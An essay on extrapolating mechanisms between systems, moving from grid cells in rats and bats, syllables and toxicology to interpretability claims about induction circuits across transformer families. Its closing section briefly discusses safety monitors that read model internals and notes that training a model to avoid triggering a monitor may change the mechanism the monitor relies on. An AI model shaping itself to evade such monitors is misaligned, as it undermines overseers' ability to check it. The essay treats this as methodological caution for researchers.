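After the animal has moved a distance $d_i$ in the preferred direction, the oscillator is ahead of the baseline by $2\pi\beta d_i$, so the two are in step once every $1/\beta$ centimetres. For example, if $\beta$ is 0.02 cycles per centimetre and the baseline is 8 Hz, a rat running at 20 cm per second in the preferred direction speeds the oscillator up to 8.4 Hz. The oscillator then gains a full cycle on the baseline every 2.5 seconds, or 50 cm. The places where the two are in step form parallel bands 50 cm apart. Three oscillators with preferred directions 60 degrees apart give three sets of bands, which cross in a triangular grid with a spacing of about 58 cm.

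Neil Burgess, who helped develop the theory, recalls in *Oscillations and Boundaries in My Route Through the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* (2025) that it seemed "elegant but somewhat far-fetched" at first. It soon gained experimental support. In April 2011, *The Spatial Periodicity of Grid Cells Is Not Sustained During Reduced Theta Oscillations* reported that grid patterns vanished in rats when an anaesthetic in the medial septum, the region that paces theta, weakened the rhythm. Place cells, which usually fire in a single area, kept more of their pattern.

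All this evidence came from rodents, whose grid cells always occur together with theta. In *Grid cells without theta oscillations in the entorhinal cortex of bats*, Yartsev, Witter and Ulanovsky (2011) looked for a species in which the two might occur separately. They recorded 70 neurons in Egyptian fruit bats crawling around a box and classified 25 as grid cells. The grids closely resembled those of rats, but 24 of the 25 cells showed no theta rhythm in their firing. Theta appeared only in short bursts, on average 37 seconds apart, and the grids remained when they discarded the data from those bursts. They concluded that grids do not depend on continuous theta.

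### Checking the measurement

In defence of the theory, Barry, Bush and colleagues (2012) pointed out in *Models of grid cells and theta oscillations* that the bats crawled at about 4 cm per second, compared with 18 for their rats, and that the bats' grid cells fired about a tenth as fast. A rhythm is hard to detect in a cell that rarely fires twice within a fraction of a second. To test this explanation, they took recordings of 85 rat grid cells, kept only the periods of slow movement, and randomly deleted spikes until the firing rates matched the bats'. The share of cells with detectable theta fell from 58 per cent to 2 per cent. Their simulation of the interference model also lost its detectable rhythm at such low rates, even though interference was producing the grid.

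This was a legitimate challenge because it showed that the test could miss theta in animals known to have it. In a reply published alongside it, Yartsev and colleagues said that 4 cm per second is active movement for a bat but almost standing still for a rat, and that theta is weak in rats that stand still. When Barry and colleagues matched only the firing rates, 14 per cent of the rat cells still had detectable theta (about 24 per cent of those that had it originally), compared with only one bat cell in 25.

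The strength of the bat evidence depends heavily on which percentage is the right comparison. If the true rate of rhythmic cells were 14 per cent, a sample of 25 cells would include at most one about 12 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent of the time if the true rate were 24 per cent. The bat data were therefore suggestive but did not settle the question. Yartsev and colleagues proposed a better test using recordings from flying bats, which move faster and whose neurons should fire more.

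Eliav, Geva-Sagiv and colleagues (2018), in *Nonoscillatory Phase Coding and Synchronization in the Bat Hippocampal Formation*, made such recordings. Their sample included 44 interneurons, which fire fast enough to make any rhythm easy to detect, and they searched from 1 to 20 Hz in case the bats' rhythm was slower than the rats'. By both of their methods of analysis, 273 of 409 rat cells were rhythmic, compared with none of 166 bat cells. Low firing rates are therefore no longer a plausible explanation for the missing rhythm in the hippocampus. The evidence about grid cells is less direct, because the fast-firing cells were in the hippocampus and the 25 grid cells in the sample came from crawling bats.

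Barry and colleagues had also suggested that interference might set up the grids while bats are getting to know the box, and that learned landmarks might then maintain them. No recording from a familiar box could count against that. To make the suggestion testable, its defenders would have to predict that theta appears while a bat explores somewhere new, and treat its absence as evidence against the suggestion.

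### Timing without a regular rhythm

Another way to defend the claim is to redescribe the mechanism. In rodents, a place or grid cell fires at progressively earlier points in the theta cycle as the animal crosses one of the cell's firing fields. This phase precession means that the timing of a spike carries information about location. Eliav and colleagues found that some bat cells show the same shift relative to irregular fluctuations in the surrounding electrical activity. About 44 per cent of the main cells in one part of the hippocampus tended to fire at a particular point in these fluctuations, and 38 per cent of place cells had a timing code for position. Both figures are lower than most of those reported for rodents.

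In *Advantages and detection of phase coding in the absence of rhythmicity*, Bush and Burgess (2020) showed in a simulation that phase coding can work well without a steady rhythm. They gave 200 simulated grid cells an irregular background signal recorded from the human hippocampus. The timing of the cells' firing indicated position as reliably as it did with a constant 8 Hz rhythm. But Bush and Burgess wrote the grid pattern into the equation for each cell's firing rate, so the simulation does not show that interference can create a grid.

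The interference theory doesn't strictly need a steady baseline either. The two oscillators drift apart at a rate of $f_i - f_0$, so if $f_0$ wanders and $f_i$ wanders with it, the difference still measures distance. But it is hard to find anything in the brain that could keep two irregular signals at exactly the right difference. Eliav and colleagues prefer a simpler account, which explains the timing of the firing but not the grid pattern. In this account, a cell fires when steadily rising excitation overcomes fluctuating inhibition, which happens earlier in each fluctuation as the excitation rises.

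The redescription therefore supports the claim that different mammals use timing codes, but not that interference produces grids. The timing claim also passes the test of making a new prediction. Eliav and colleagues suggested looking for these codes in humans and monkeys, and Burgess reports that researchers have since recorded one in humans.

Neru and Assisi (2021), in *Theta Oscillations Gate the Transmission of Reliable Sequences in the Medial Entorhinal Cortex*, offer a different model, in which theta stabilizes grid cell activity by making the network insensitive to its own feedback. They argue that other slow fluctuations do this in bats. If any fluctuation will do, the claim can hardly be proved wrong, because every active brain has some. It would be testable if it specified which fluctuations matter and implied that suppressing them in a bat would blur the grids.

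### Restricting the theory to rodents

Bats and rats could also produce the same grid pattern in different ways, as degenerate systems do. Yartsev and colleagues doubt this because the animals' grid cells are so alike in other respects. But a theory restricted to rodents still predicts that disrupting theta in a rodent should disrupt its grid pattern.

The 2011 experiment on rats is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because shutting down the medial septum does much more than weaken theta. Yartsev and colleagues note that grid cells' firing rates dropped by more than 40 per cent on average, which could upset an attractor network too. The septum also supplies acetylcholine, a chemical that makes entorhinal cells easier to excite. Pilly and Grossberg (2013), in *How reduction of theta rhythm by medial septum inactivation may covary with...*, simulated the loss of acetylcholine by making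 model cells respond more slowly. The grids deteriorated even though the model did not use interference.

Carpenter, Burgess and Barry (2017), in *Modulating medial septal cholinergic activity reduces medial entorhinal theta frequency...*, altered the activity of acetylcholine-releasing cells in the medial septum of mice. Theta slowed, but the grid patterns did not change. This is some evidence against Pilly and Grossberg's model, although a larger loss of acetylcholine might affect the grids. The result is consistent with the interference theory, because the baseline frequency cancels out in that theory and the relation between theta and running speed stayed the same.

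Lepperød, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Optogenetic pacing of medial septum parvalbumin-positive cells disrupts temporal but not spatial firing...*, ran a more selective test. They used light to drive one type of cell in the rat septum at 11 or 30 Hz, which replaced the natural theta rhythm without significantly reducing the grid cells' average firing rate. The number of grid cells with significant phase precession fell from 9 of 63 before the 11 Hz stimulation to none of 56 during it. The rhythm's frequency also stopped tracking the rat's speed, but the grid cells' firing fields stayed where they were.

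This is strong evidence against the restricted theory, which requires a frequency difference that depends on how the animal moves. Lepperød and colleagues acknowledge that such strong, regular pulses may have changed the circuit in other ways. Landmarks might also have kept the grids stable, so repeating the experiment in an unfamiliar room in the dark would help.

Moser and colleagues had already rejected interference as the source of the grid in 2014. Besides the bats, they cited monkeys, whose theta is also intermittent, and recordings from inside mouse neurons, where grid fields coincided with slow rises in voltage rather than the large theta waves the theory predicts. They also objected that modellers put in by hand the 60-degree angles that the theory should explain. Burgess now claims only that interference is one possible source of the movement signal an attractor network needs. Lepperød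 and colleagues' results count against that version too, since in models that combine the two theories, losing phase precession should disturb the grid. Neuroscientists have good reason to give up the general claim about grids but keep the one about timing.

### Arrernte syllables

Linguists long believed that every language has syllables made of a consonant followed by a vowel. If "apakat" were a word, speakers of nearly any language would divide it as a-pa-kat. In 1999 Gavan Breen and Rob Pensalfini argued that speakers of Arrernte, a language of central Australia, would divide it as ap-ak-at, and that no Arrernte syllable begins with a consonant. Part of their evidence was a play language in which speakers move the start of a word to the end. They move the equivalent of "ap", not just "a", giving "akatap". Evans and Levinson used Arrernte to show that a seemingly safe universal can turn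 out to be false.

The exception depends on an analysis, since nobody can hear directly where a syllable ends. Some Arrernte words begin with a consonant when people say them, but Breen and Pensalfini treat these as starting with a vowel that speakers leave out. So it was reasonable for other linguists to check the analysis before changing the universal.

In a commentary on Evans and Levinson's article, Andrew Nevins proposed that Arrernte has ordinary syllables after all, but that an opening consonant makes a syllable heavier. Stress in longer Arrernte words falls on the first vowel that follows a consonant, which Nevins explains by saying that a syllable without an opening consonant is too light to carry stress. The proposal does more than explain away the exception, because it implies that opening consonants can affect stress in unrelated languages, and linguists had reported such a pattern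 in Pirahã, a language of Brazil. It also has to account for the play language, where Breen and Pensalfini's analysis works well.

Berent's proposal that speakers have an overridable preference for syllables that begin with consonants faces a different problem, because it needs something that can override the preference. In the standard version of the theory, speakers of all languages share this preference and another against syllables that end with consonants. Both favor a-pa-kat over ap-ak-at, so the theory rules out Arrernte as Breen and Pensalfini describe it, whichever preference is stronger. A linguist could add a preference for syllables that end with consonants, but the theory would then allow almost any language. Testing Berent's version would require an experiment like those on English and Korean speakers. If Arrernte speakers learned invented words no more easily when the syllables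 began with consonants, that would be evidence against the preference.

The safest revision is to claim that nearly all languages have syllables beginning with a consonant. This claim implies less about the mind than Berent's or Nevins's proposal, but it remains useful whichever analysis of Arrernte is right, and evidence from newly studied languages can still prove it wrong.

### A model family without the circuit

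Suppose 12 unrelated model families all continue repeated sequences using a previous-token head and an induction head. Then a team examines an imaginary family called Heron. Its models continue repeated sequences almost perfectly, but the team finds no head that attends mainly to the previous token.

The team should first check whether many heads each do part of the work, with none contributing enough to pass the test. If so, removing the 20 heads that attend most to the previous token should stop the induction heads from attending to the right position, and restoring the missing information should reverse the effect. If removing the whole group has no effect, the team should stop looking for a hidden version of the circuit.

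Narrowing a claim after an exception requires a reason that leads to new predictions. Changing the claim to "all transformers except Heron use a previous-token head" predicts nothing new about any other model. But Heron might store position numbers with its tokens and use the second method that Elhage and colleagues noted, stepping one place forward from the earlier token's position. The claim could then legitimately become "transformers that do not store positions this way use a previous-token head", because this revision makes at least two new predictions. Increasing the stored position of the earlier token by one should make Heron copy the word after the correct one, and a small Heron model retrained without stored positions should develop the usual circuit.

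If nobody can explain the exception, the team can instead report how often the mechanism holds. Twelve successes in 12 families gave an upper bound of 22 per cent on the share of exceptions. With one exception in 13 families, the bound rises to about 32 per cent, assuming that the families are independent draws from the population.

The team could also make the description more abstract, and how far it goes matters:

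| Description | Would looking up positions fit it? | What could refute it |
|---|---|---|
| One component records which token came before, and another uses the record | No | A model that succeeds without any such record |
| The model finds the earlier occurrence and copies what followed | Yes | A model that relies on memorised word pairs |
| The model uses earlier text to continue the sequence | Yes | Nothing that performs the task on random tokens |

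The second description is a reasonable fallback, and the team could test it by replacing the token that followed the earlier occurrence. The third only restates the behaviour. If Heron also fails the tests of the second description, and other families turn out to use still other methods, the team should drop the general claim and describe each family separately.

### Reporting a failed search

A claim that a model lacks a circuit is only as strong as the search behind it. Beetz (2024), in *A perspective on neuroethology*, describes how researchers failed to find place cells in quail, but others later found them in tufted titmice, which store food and have excellent spatial memories. The chances of finding them were lower in zebra finches, which do not store food. Quail may lack place cells, or they may have too few for that search to detect.

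We can calculate how much a failed search should change our minds. Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that the model has the circuit, and $s$ the probability that the search finds a circuit that is there. If the search never reports a circuit that is absent, the probability that the model has it after a failed search is

$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + 1 - p}.$$

Suppose earlier results make us 90 per cent confident that Heron has the circuit. If we then search Heron with a method that detects half of all such circuits and find nothing, our confidence falls only to 82 per cent. If the method detects 99 per cent of them, our confidence falls to 8 per cent.

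Researchers therefore need to measure $s$. They can edit a head in several Heron models so that it attends to the previous token, then run the search without specifying where the head is. They can also follow Barry and colleagues, who degraded data from animals known to have theta until it resembled the data from bats. If the team could test Heron on only 50 prompts, they should check how often 50 prompts are enough to find the circuit in Pythia. Several controls are necessary, because even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a detection rate of 74 per cent. At that rate, a failed search would still leave us 70 per cent confident that Heron has the circuit.

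A useful report of a failed search would include:

1. the definition of the circuit and the threshold for counting a component as part of it;
2. which components the team searched, on how many prompts, and whether it removed them singly or in groups;
3. how many known or planted circuits the same search found;
4. how well the model performs the task, since a model that can't do it is a different kind of exception.

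The wording should match the evidence. "We found no previous-token head" reports the result of a search. "No single head is necessary" reports the result of removing heads one at a time, and is compatible with a circuit that has backups. "The model does not use this circuit" requires a search with a high detection rate, and preferably a demonstration of what the model does instead.

Researchers should publish failed searches even when they can't explain them. Suppose 30 teams each look for the same circuit in a different, unrelated model, and the five that fail don't publish. Readers would see 25 successes and no failures, and would calculate that at most 11 per cent of models lack the circuit, even though the search failed in 17 per cent of the models tested.

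## Predicting models that have not been examined

A team that finds the same circuit in 12 unrelated model families could assume that an unexamined thirteenth has it too, as long as nobody knows of a relevant difference. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this inference simple induction, as Trott explains in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*.

If we start out treating every possible share of families with the circuit as equally likely, the probability that the next family has it after $n$ successes and no failures is

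$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

After 12 successes, Laplace's rule of succession puts the probability of success in the next model family at 13/14, or 93 per cent. But the rule assumes that the next family is drawn at random from the same population, and a large commercial model is not a random draw from the open models that researchers happen to study. Trott adds that simple induction is easiest to defend when we know least, because we are then unaware of any differences between the models.

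A finding may not carry over even between close relatives. *Extrapolation of Carcinogenicity Between Species* (Gold, Manley and Ames, 1992) compared rats, mice and hamsters tested under similar conditions. A chemical that caused cancer in one species also caused it in a second only about 75 per cent of the time.

### The extrapolator's circle

To improve on simple induction, a researcher needs evidence that the unexamined system, or target, works like the systems already studied. In *Extrapolation of causal effects*, Khosrowi (2019) explains a problem with getting this evidence, which Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. Suppose that in the studied system X affects Z, and Z affects Y. If we check that both links exist in the target, we have already shown that X affects Y there and no longer need the studied system, but without checking, we have no good reason to think that the two systems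 are alike.

In the 1990s the philosophers Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks used the same reasoning against much of animal research. They said that an animal model can be used either to suggest hypotheses about people or to test them. Testing requires that the animal and human mechanisms have no differences that matter, and establishing that would require the experiments on people that animal experiments are meant to avoid. LaFollette and Shanks also thought that evolution makes such differences likely. For example, people and pigs both get rid of phenol, but people mostly do it by attaching sulphate, and pigs almost entirely by another reaction. They concluded that animals are a good source of hypotheses but probably a poor way to test them. *Evaluating animal models* calls their classification influential but flawed, and proposes one based on how scientists actually use animals.

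LaFollette and Shanks were right to be cautious, but a researcher does not always need the whole mechanism to match. In Steel's alternative, comparative process tracing, the researcher first works out each stage of the process in the studied system, then compares the target only at the stages where a difference is likely and would change the conclusion.

Late stages are especially useful to compare. If a cause can affect the outcome only through one late stage, that stage is a bottleneck. When changing the cause in the target also changes the bottleneck, any differences at earlier stages have not blocked the effect, so one comparison can replace several. This comparison shows that the cause has an influence, but not how large it is, and the researcher still has to assume that the link from the bottleneck to the outcome holds in the target.

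### Aflatoxin in mice, rats and people

Aflatoxin B1 is a poison made by moulds that grow on food such as peanuts. It causes liver cancer in rats, but in one experiment mice developed no tumours even at 150,000 parts per billion. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too. Nobody could ethically feed people aflatoxin to find out whether humans respond more like rats or mice.

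Aflatoxin is harmless until liver enzymes turn it into a reactive form that binds to DNA. Other enzymes can attach a molecule called glutathione to this form, neutralising it before it binds. The table gives rates measured in liver extracts, from the review by Eaton, Williams and Coulombe (2025), *Species Differences in the Biotransformation of Aflatoxin B1*.

| Stage | Mouse | Rat | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
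| Activation | Nearly twice the rat's rate | Baseline | About a third of the rat's rate |
| Neutralising with glutathione | About 50 times the rat's rate | Baseline | Little or none detectable |

A researcher who compared only activation would have expected mice to be in the most danger. A crude estimate that includes both stages predicts that mice should have 2/50, or 4 per cent, as much DNA damage as rats. The measured figure was 1.2 per cent. When experimenters depleted the mice's glutathione, binding to DNA rose 30-fold, which is good causal evidence that neutralisation explains much of the difference. The size of the difference is less certain, because another laboratory found that mouse liver neutralised the poison only 10 times as fast as rat liver.

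At this decisive stage, people resemble rats much more than mice. Human cells in a dish also developed the same kind of mutation as cells in live rats. Steel concluded that the rat was the better model, as researchers had without following the whole process in a living person.

They knew which stage to check because they had studied two animals that reacted differently. With rats alone, they would have had little reason to focus on glutathione. Similarly, if interpretability researchers find that two open models do the same task with different circuits, the point where the circuits differ is the first thing to check in a new model.

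Khosrowi points out, however, that researchers had already observed both aflatoxin exposure and liver cancer in people, and only had to establish whether one caused the other. Predicting an effect that has never occurred is harder. For example, free bed nets may reduce malaria in one region, but people in another might use them for fishing, and researchers can't observe how people there use the nets until someone hands them out. They can still test parts of the process, such as whether the insecticide on the nets kills local mosquitoes, and ask people what they would do with a net.

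### Fly clocks and mouse clocks

Biologists often assume that related species have inherited the same mechanism, then look for each of its parts. *Generalization and Discovery by Assuming Conserved Mechanisms* (Bechtel, 2009) describes how this worked for the internal clock that gives animals a daily rhythm.

Researchers first worked out much of the clock in fruit flies. A gene called *per* produces the protein PER, which builds up, enters the cell's nucleus and switches off its own gene. PER needs a partner, TIM, to get into the nucleus. As PER breaks down, the gene switches on again, and the cycle takes about 24 hours. Biologists then found three versions of *per* in mammals. They discovered CLOCK and BMAL1, the proteins that switch *per* on, in mice first, and this led them to the fly versions.

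The search for the remaining parts turned up differences:

| Job | Flies | Mammals |
|---|---|---|
| Switching *per* on | CLOCK and BMAL1 | CLOCK and BMAL1 |
| Switching *per* off | PER and TIM | PER and CRY |
| Resetting the clock by light | CRY | Melanopsin |

At first, biologists assumed that CRY was a light sensor in mammals too. In 1998 a team found that mice without one form of CRY had a longer daily cycle in total darkness. Losing a light sensor should not have changed the cycle in darkness, but the team tried to explain the result away. The next year, other researchers reported that mice lacking both forms lost their rhythm in darkness, so CRY had to be part of the clock itself. Biologists then looked for another light sensor in mammals and found melanopsin. In 2009 they still did not know whether TIM had kept any role in the mammalian clock.

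The assumption of a shared mechanism was useful here because biologists could test every guess in mice. The case therefore supports using one system to suggest hypotheses about another, as LaFollette and Shanks recommended, but not relying on those hypotheses before testing them. The assumption is also weaker for separately trained networks, which have no common ancestor. Interpretability researchers can still use the method. If a new model has the expected head but that head does something else, they should look for the component that does its usual job.

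### From small open models to a large one

*Exemplary and Surrogate Models* distinguishes a model organism that represents a large group, such as zebrafish for vertebrates, from one that stands in for a particular target, such as rats for people. Pythia could serve either purpose. A model used to represent transformers in general should be typical, but one that stands in for a particular commercial model should resemble that model at the stages likely to differ, even if this makes the stand-in unusual. Abramson asks neuroscientists who use a single strain to justify their choice, and interpretability researchers should likewise justify their choice of stand-in.

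For the claim that a large transformer copies repeated text with a previous-token head and an induction head, four checks would carry the most weight:

1. **Design.** Find out whether the model stores position numbers with its tokens or mixes the previous token into its keys. Either would make another method possible.
2. **Trend with size.** Run the same intervention on open models of increasing size, up to the largest available. If the effect fades as models grow, the prediction for a still larger one is weak.
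3. **The likeliest difference.** Test how the induction head finds the right place. In the sequence A B C D A B, position 3 normally records that B came before it, and position 4 records that C did. If we swap these two records, a model with the usual circuit should predict D instead of C.
4. **Other routes.** Remove all the induction heads and see whether copying stops. If it continues, they are not a bottleneck.

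The fourth check matters because MLP blocks also contributed to copying in the small models studied in *Reading Without a Reader*. Steel's shortcut would be unsafe in such a model, because comparing only the head would miss the MLP blocks' contribution.

Extrapolating a trend from small models to larger ones can also give wrong predictions. Fu and colleagues' small language models did not learn remainders after division by 7 and 9, but the much larger DeepSeek-V3 did. A large model may also keep the old circuit and add a new one that contributes most to the output.

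*Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* compares four ways of reasoning from animals to people and concludes that the most reliable are those that most directly establish that the mechanisms are similar. By that standard, the swap is stronger evidence than a long list of matching behaviours, but researchers need the model's weights to do it.

### What an outsider can learn from queries

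Neuroscientists have a similar problem with people, whose brain activity they can usually measure only from outside, with scanners. In animals, they can record and control individual cells. *Cross-species neuroscience* (Barron, Mars and colleagues, 2020) recommends using both kinds of measurement in the same animal, and the same measurement in animals and people. Researchers can then learn which cellular events accompany which scanner signals.

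Toxicologists call a related approach the parallelogram. Sutter (1995) traces it to a scheme from the late 1970s for estimating damage that is hard to measure directly. A toxicologist might measure the damage in live rats, rat cells and human cells, then use all three to estimate the damage in living people. Similarly, a researcher can query open models, intervene on them, and query a closed model, then use all three results to estimate what an intervention on the closed model would show.

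The estimate is only as good as the query test. Suppose we are 80 per cent confident that a closed model has the usual induction circuit. If it continues repeated random sequences, we learn almost nothing, because a model with a different copying mechanism would do that too. Now suppose we find a particular error that 95 per cent of open models with the circuit make, but only 20 per cent of those that copy in another way. If the closed model makes this error, our confidence should rise to

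$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.95}{0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.2} = 0.95.$$

This assumes that the error is as informative about the closed model as it is about open ones, which an outsider cannot check.

| With queries alone, an outsider can establish that | But not that |
|---|---|
| The model copies random sequences, and its accuracy falls with distance | Particular heads do the copying |
| It makes an error that the proposed circuit predicts | No other mechanism would cause the same error |
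| It lacks a behaviour that the claim predicted | It lacks the circuit, since other components might suppress it |
| Its answers changed between March and June | The developer changed the weights and not the hidden instructions |

Access to a model's output probabilities helps distinguish mechanisms that produce the same answers. Two networks that always add correctly on a clock face give identical answers, but one that uses the pizza method should be less confident for some pairs of numbers than for others. A developer could also run an outside team's interventions and publish the results without releasing the weights. Readers would have to trust the developer, but they would have evidence about the mechanism as well as the behaviour.

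### Writing the prediction down first

A researcher who examines a new model and then announces that it fits the theory can easily adjust the theory along the way. Publishing the prediction first prevents this, provided that it is specific enough to fail. A prediction about the induction circuit might look like this:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Population | The first ten families of open transformer language models released after 1 January 2027 that have at least 10 billion weights, no inherited weights, and the ability to continue repeated random sequences |
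| Measure | The share of 1,000 random sequences in which swapping the two previous-token records makes the model copy the token we expect |
| Match | At least 80 per cent, and no more than 10 per cent when we swap the outputs of the same number of random heads |
| Failure | Three or more of the ten families do not match |
| Exclusions | Models that cannot do the task, which the team lists separately |

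The team should also calculate how much evidence a success would provide. If the families are independent, the prediction has a 93 per cent chance of succeeding when 90 per cent of such families have the circuit, a 38 per cent chance when 70 per cent have it, and a 5 per cent chance when half have it. A success would therefore be good evidence against a true share of 50 per cent, but only modest evidence against 70 per cent.

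The most informative predictions are those that extrapolating from past results would get wrong. Anyone who has seen 12 successes would predict a thirteenth. A theory that attributes induction heads to repetition in the training text predicts that a model trained without repetition will lack them, which few people would guess from the 12 successes alone. Trott suggests measuring the whole field's progress in a similar way, by whether it can classify models so as to predict which pairs will share a mechanism, and in which respects.

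### If software can examine every model

If automated circuit discovery can find the circuits in any new model within minutes, predicting them from other models may seem unnecessary.

Trott replies that a theory of generality is partly an account of what makes models alike or different, so it would be a sign of scientific progress even if nobody needed it to make predictions. Trott adds that automation would produce descriptions of a huge number of models, and researchers could make sense of these only if they had shared terms for comparing them.

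Both replies are reasonable, but they are about the value of theory to science. An engineer who wants to know how one model works could accept them and still run the software. For that engineer, the objection is mostly right, because direct examination is better evidence than any extrapolation. Researchers should prefer direct examination whenever possible.

However, the engineer still relies on the general claim that the software works on this model. Developers of such tools check them on models whose circuits people already understand, and most of those models are small. Trusting the results on a much larger model is another extrapolation, and it is circular in the same way, because confirming them would require already knowing the circuit. Developers can partly avoid this problem by planting a known circuit in the large model. Repeated searches of one model can also find quite different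 circuits, so someone has to decide which differences matter.

Software also cannot examine a model that a company keeps private or has not yet trained. A developer choosing between two training methods has to use existing models to predict what mechanisms each method will produce.

### When safety depends on the answer

Trott notes in a review that how much error we should accept in an extrapolation depends on what we could lose or gain by relying on it. A researcher deciding which layer to examine first loses only an afternoon if the guess is wrong, so simple induction is good enough for that choice.

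Suppose instead that a company wants to replace an expensive safeguard with a monitor that reads a mechanism researchers have found only in other models. The change saves $1 million if the company's model has the mechanism, but if it doesn't, the monitor misses something that costs $99 million. The change is therefore worthwhile only if the probability that the mechanism is missing is below 1 per cent. By simple induction, that probability is 7 per cent after 12 successes, and getting it down to 1 per cent would take 98 unrelated families without an exception. The company should examine its own model instead, which it can do because it has the weights. A regulator should ask for the results of interventions on that model rather than accept evidence from other models.

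When a mechanism is dangerous, weak evidence from other models can justify a precaution, but removing a safeguard requires much stronger evidence. For example, if a $1 million precaution would prevent a $99 million loss, it is worth taking even if the model has only a 2 per cent chance of having the mechanism.

An intervention can also change the system it relies on. Steel's example is an irrigation project in a Malaysian village that allowed farmers to grow two rice crops a year instead of one. Villagers earned more at first, but the faster schedule led landowners to replace labourers with harvesting machines, and poor villagers' wages fell. In the same way, a company that trains a model to avoid setting off a monitor may change the mechanism the monitor reads. The company should repeat the interventions after any such training, even if the model passed them before.
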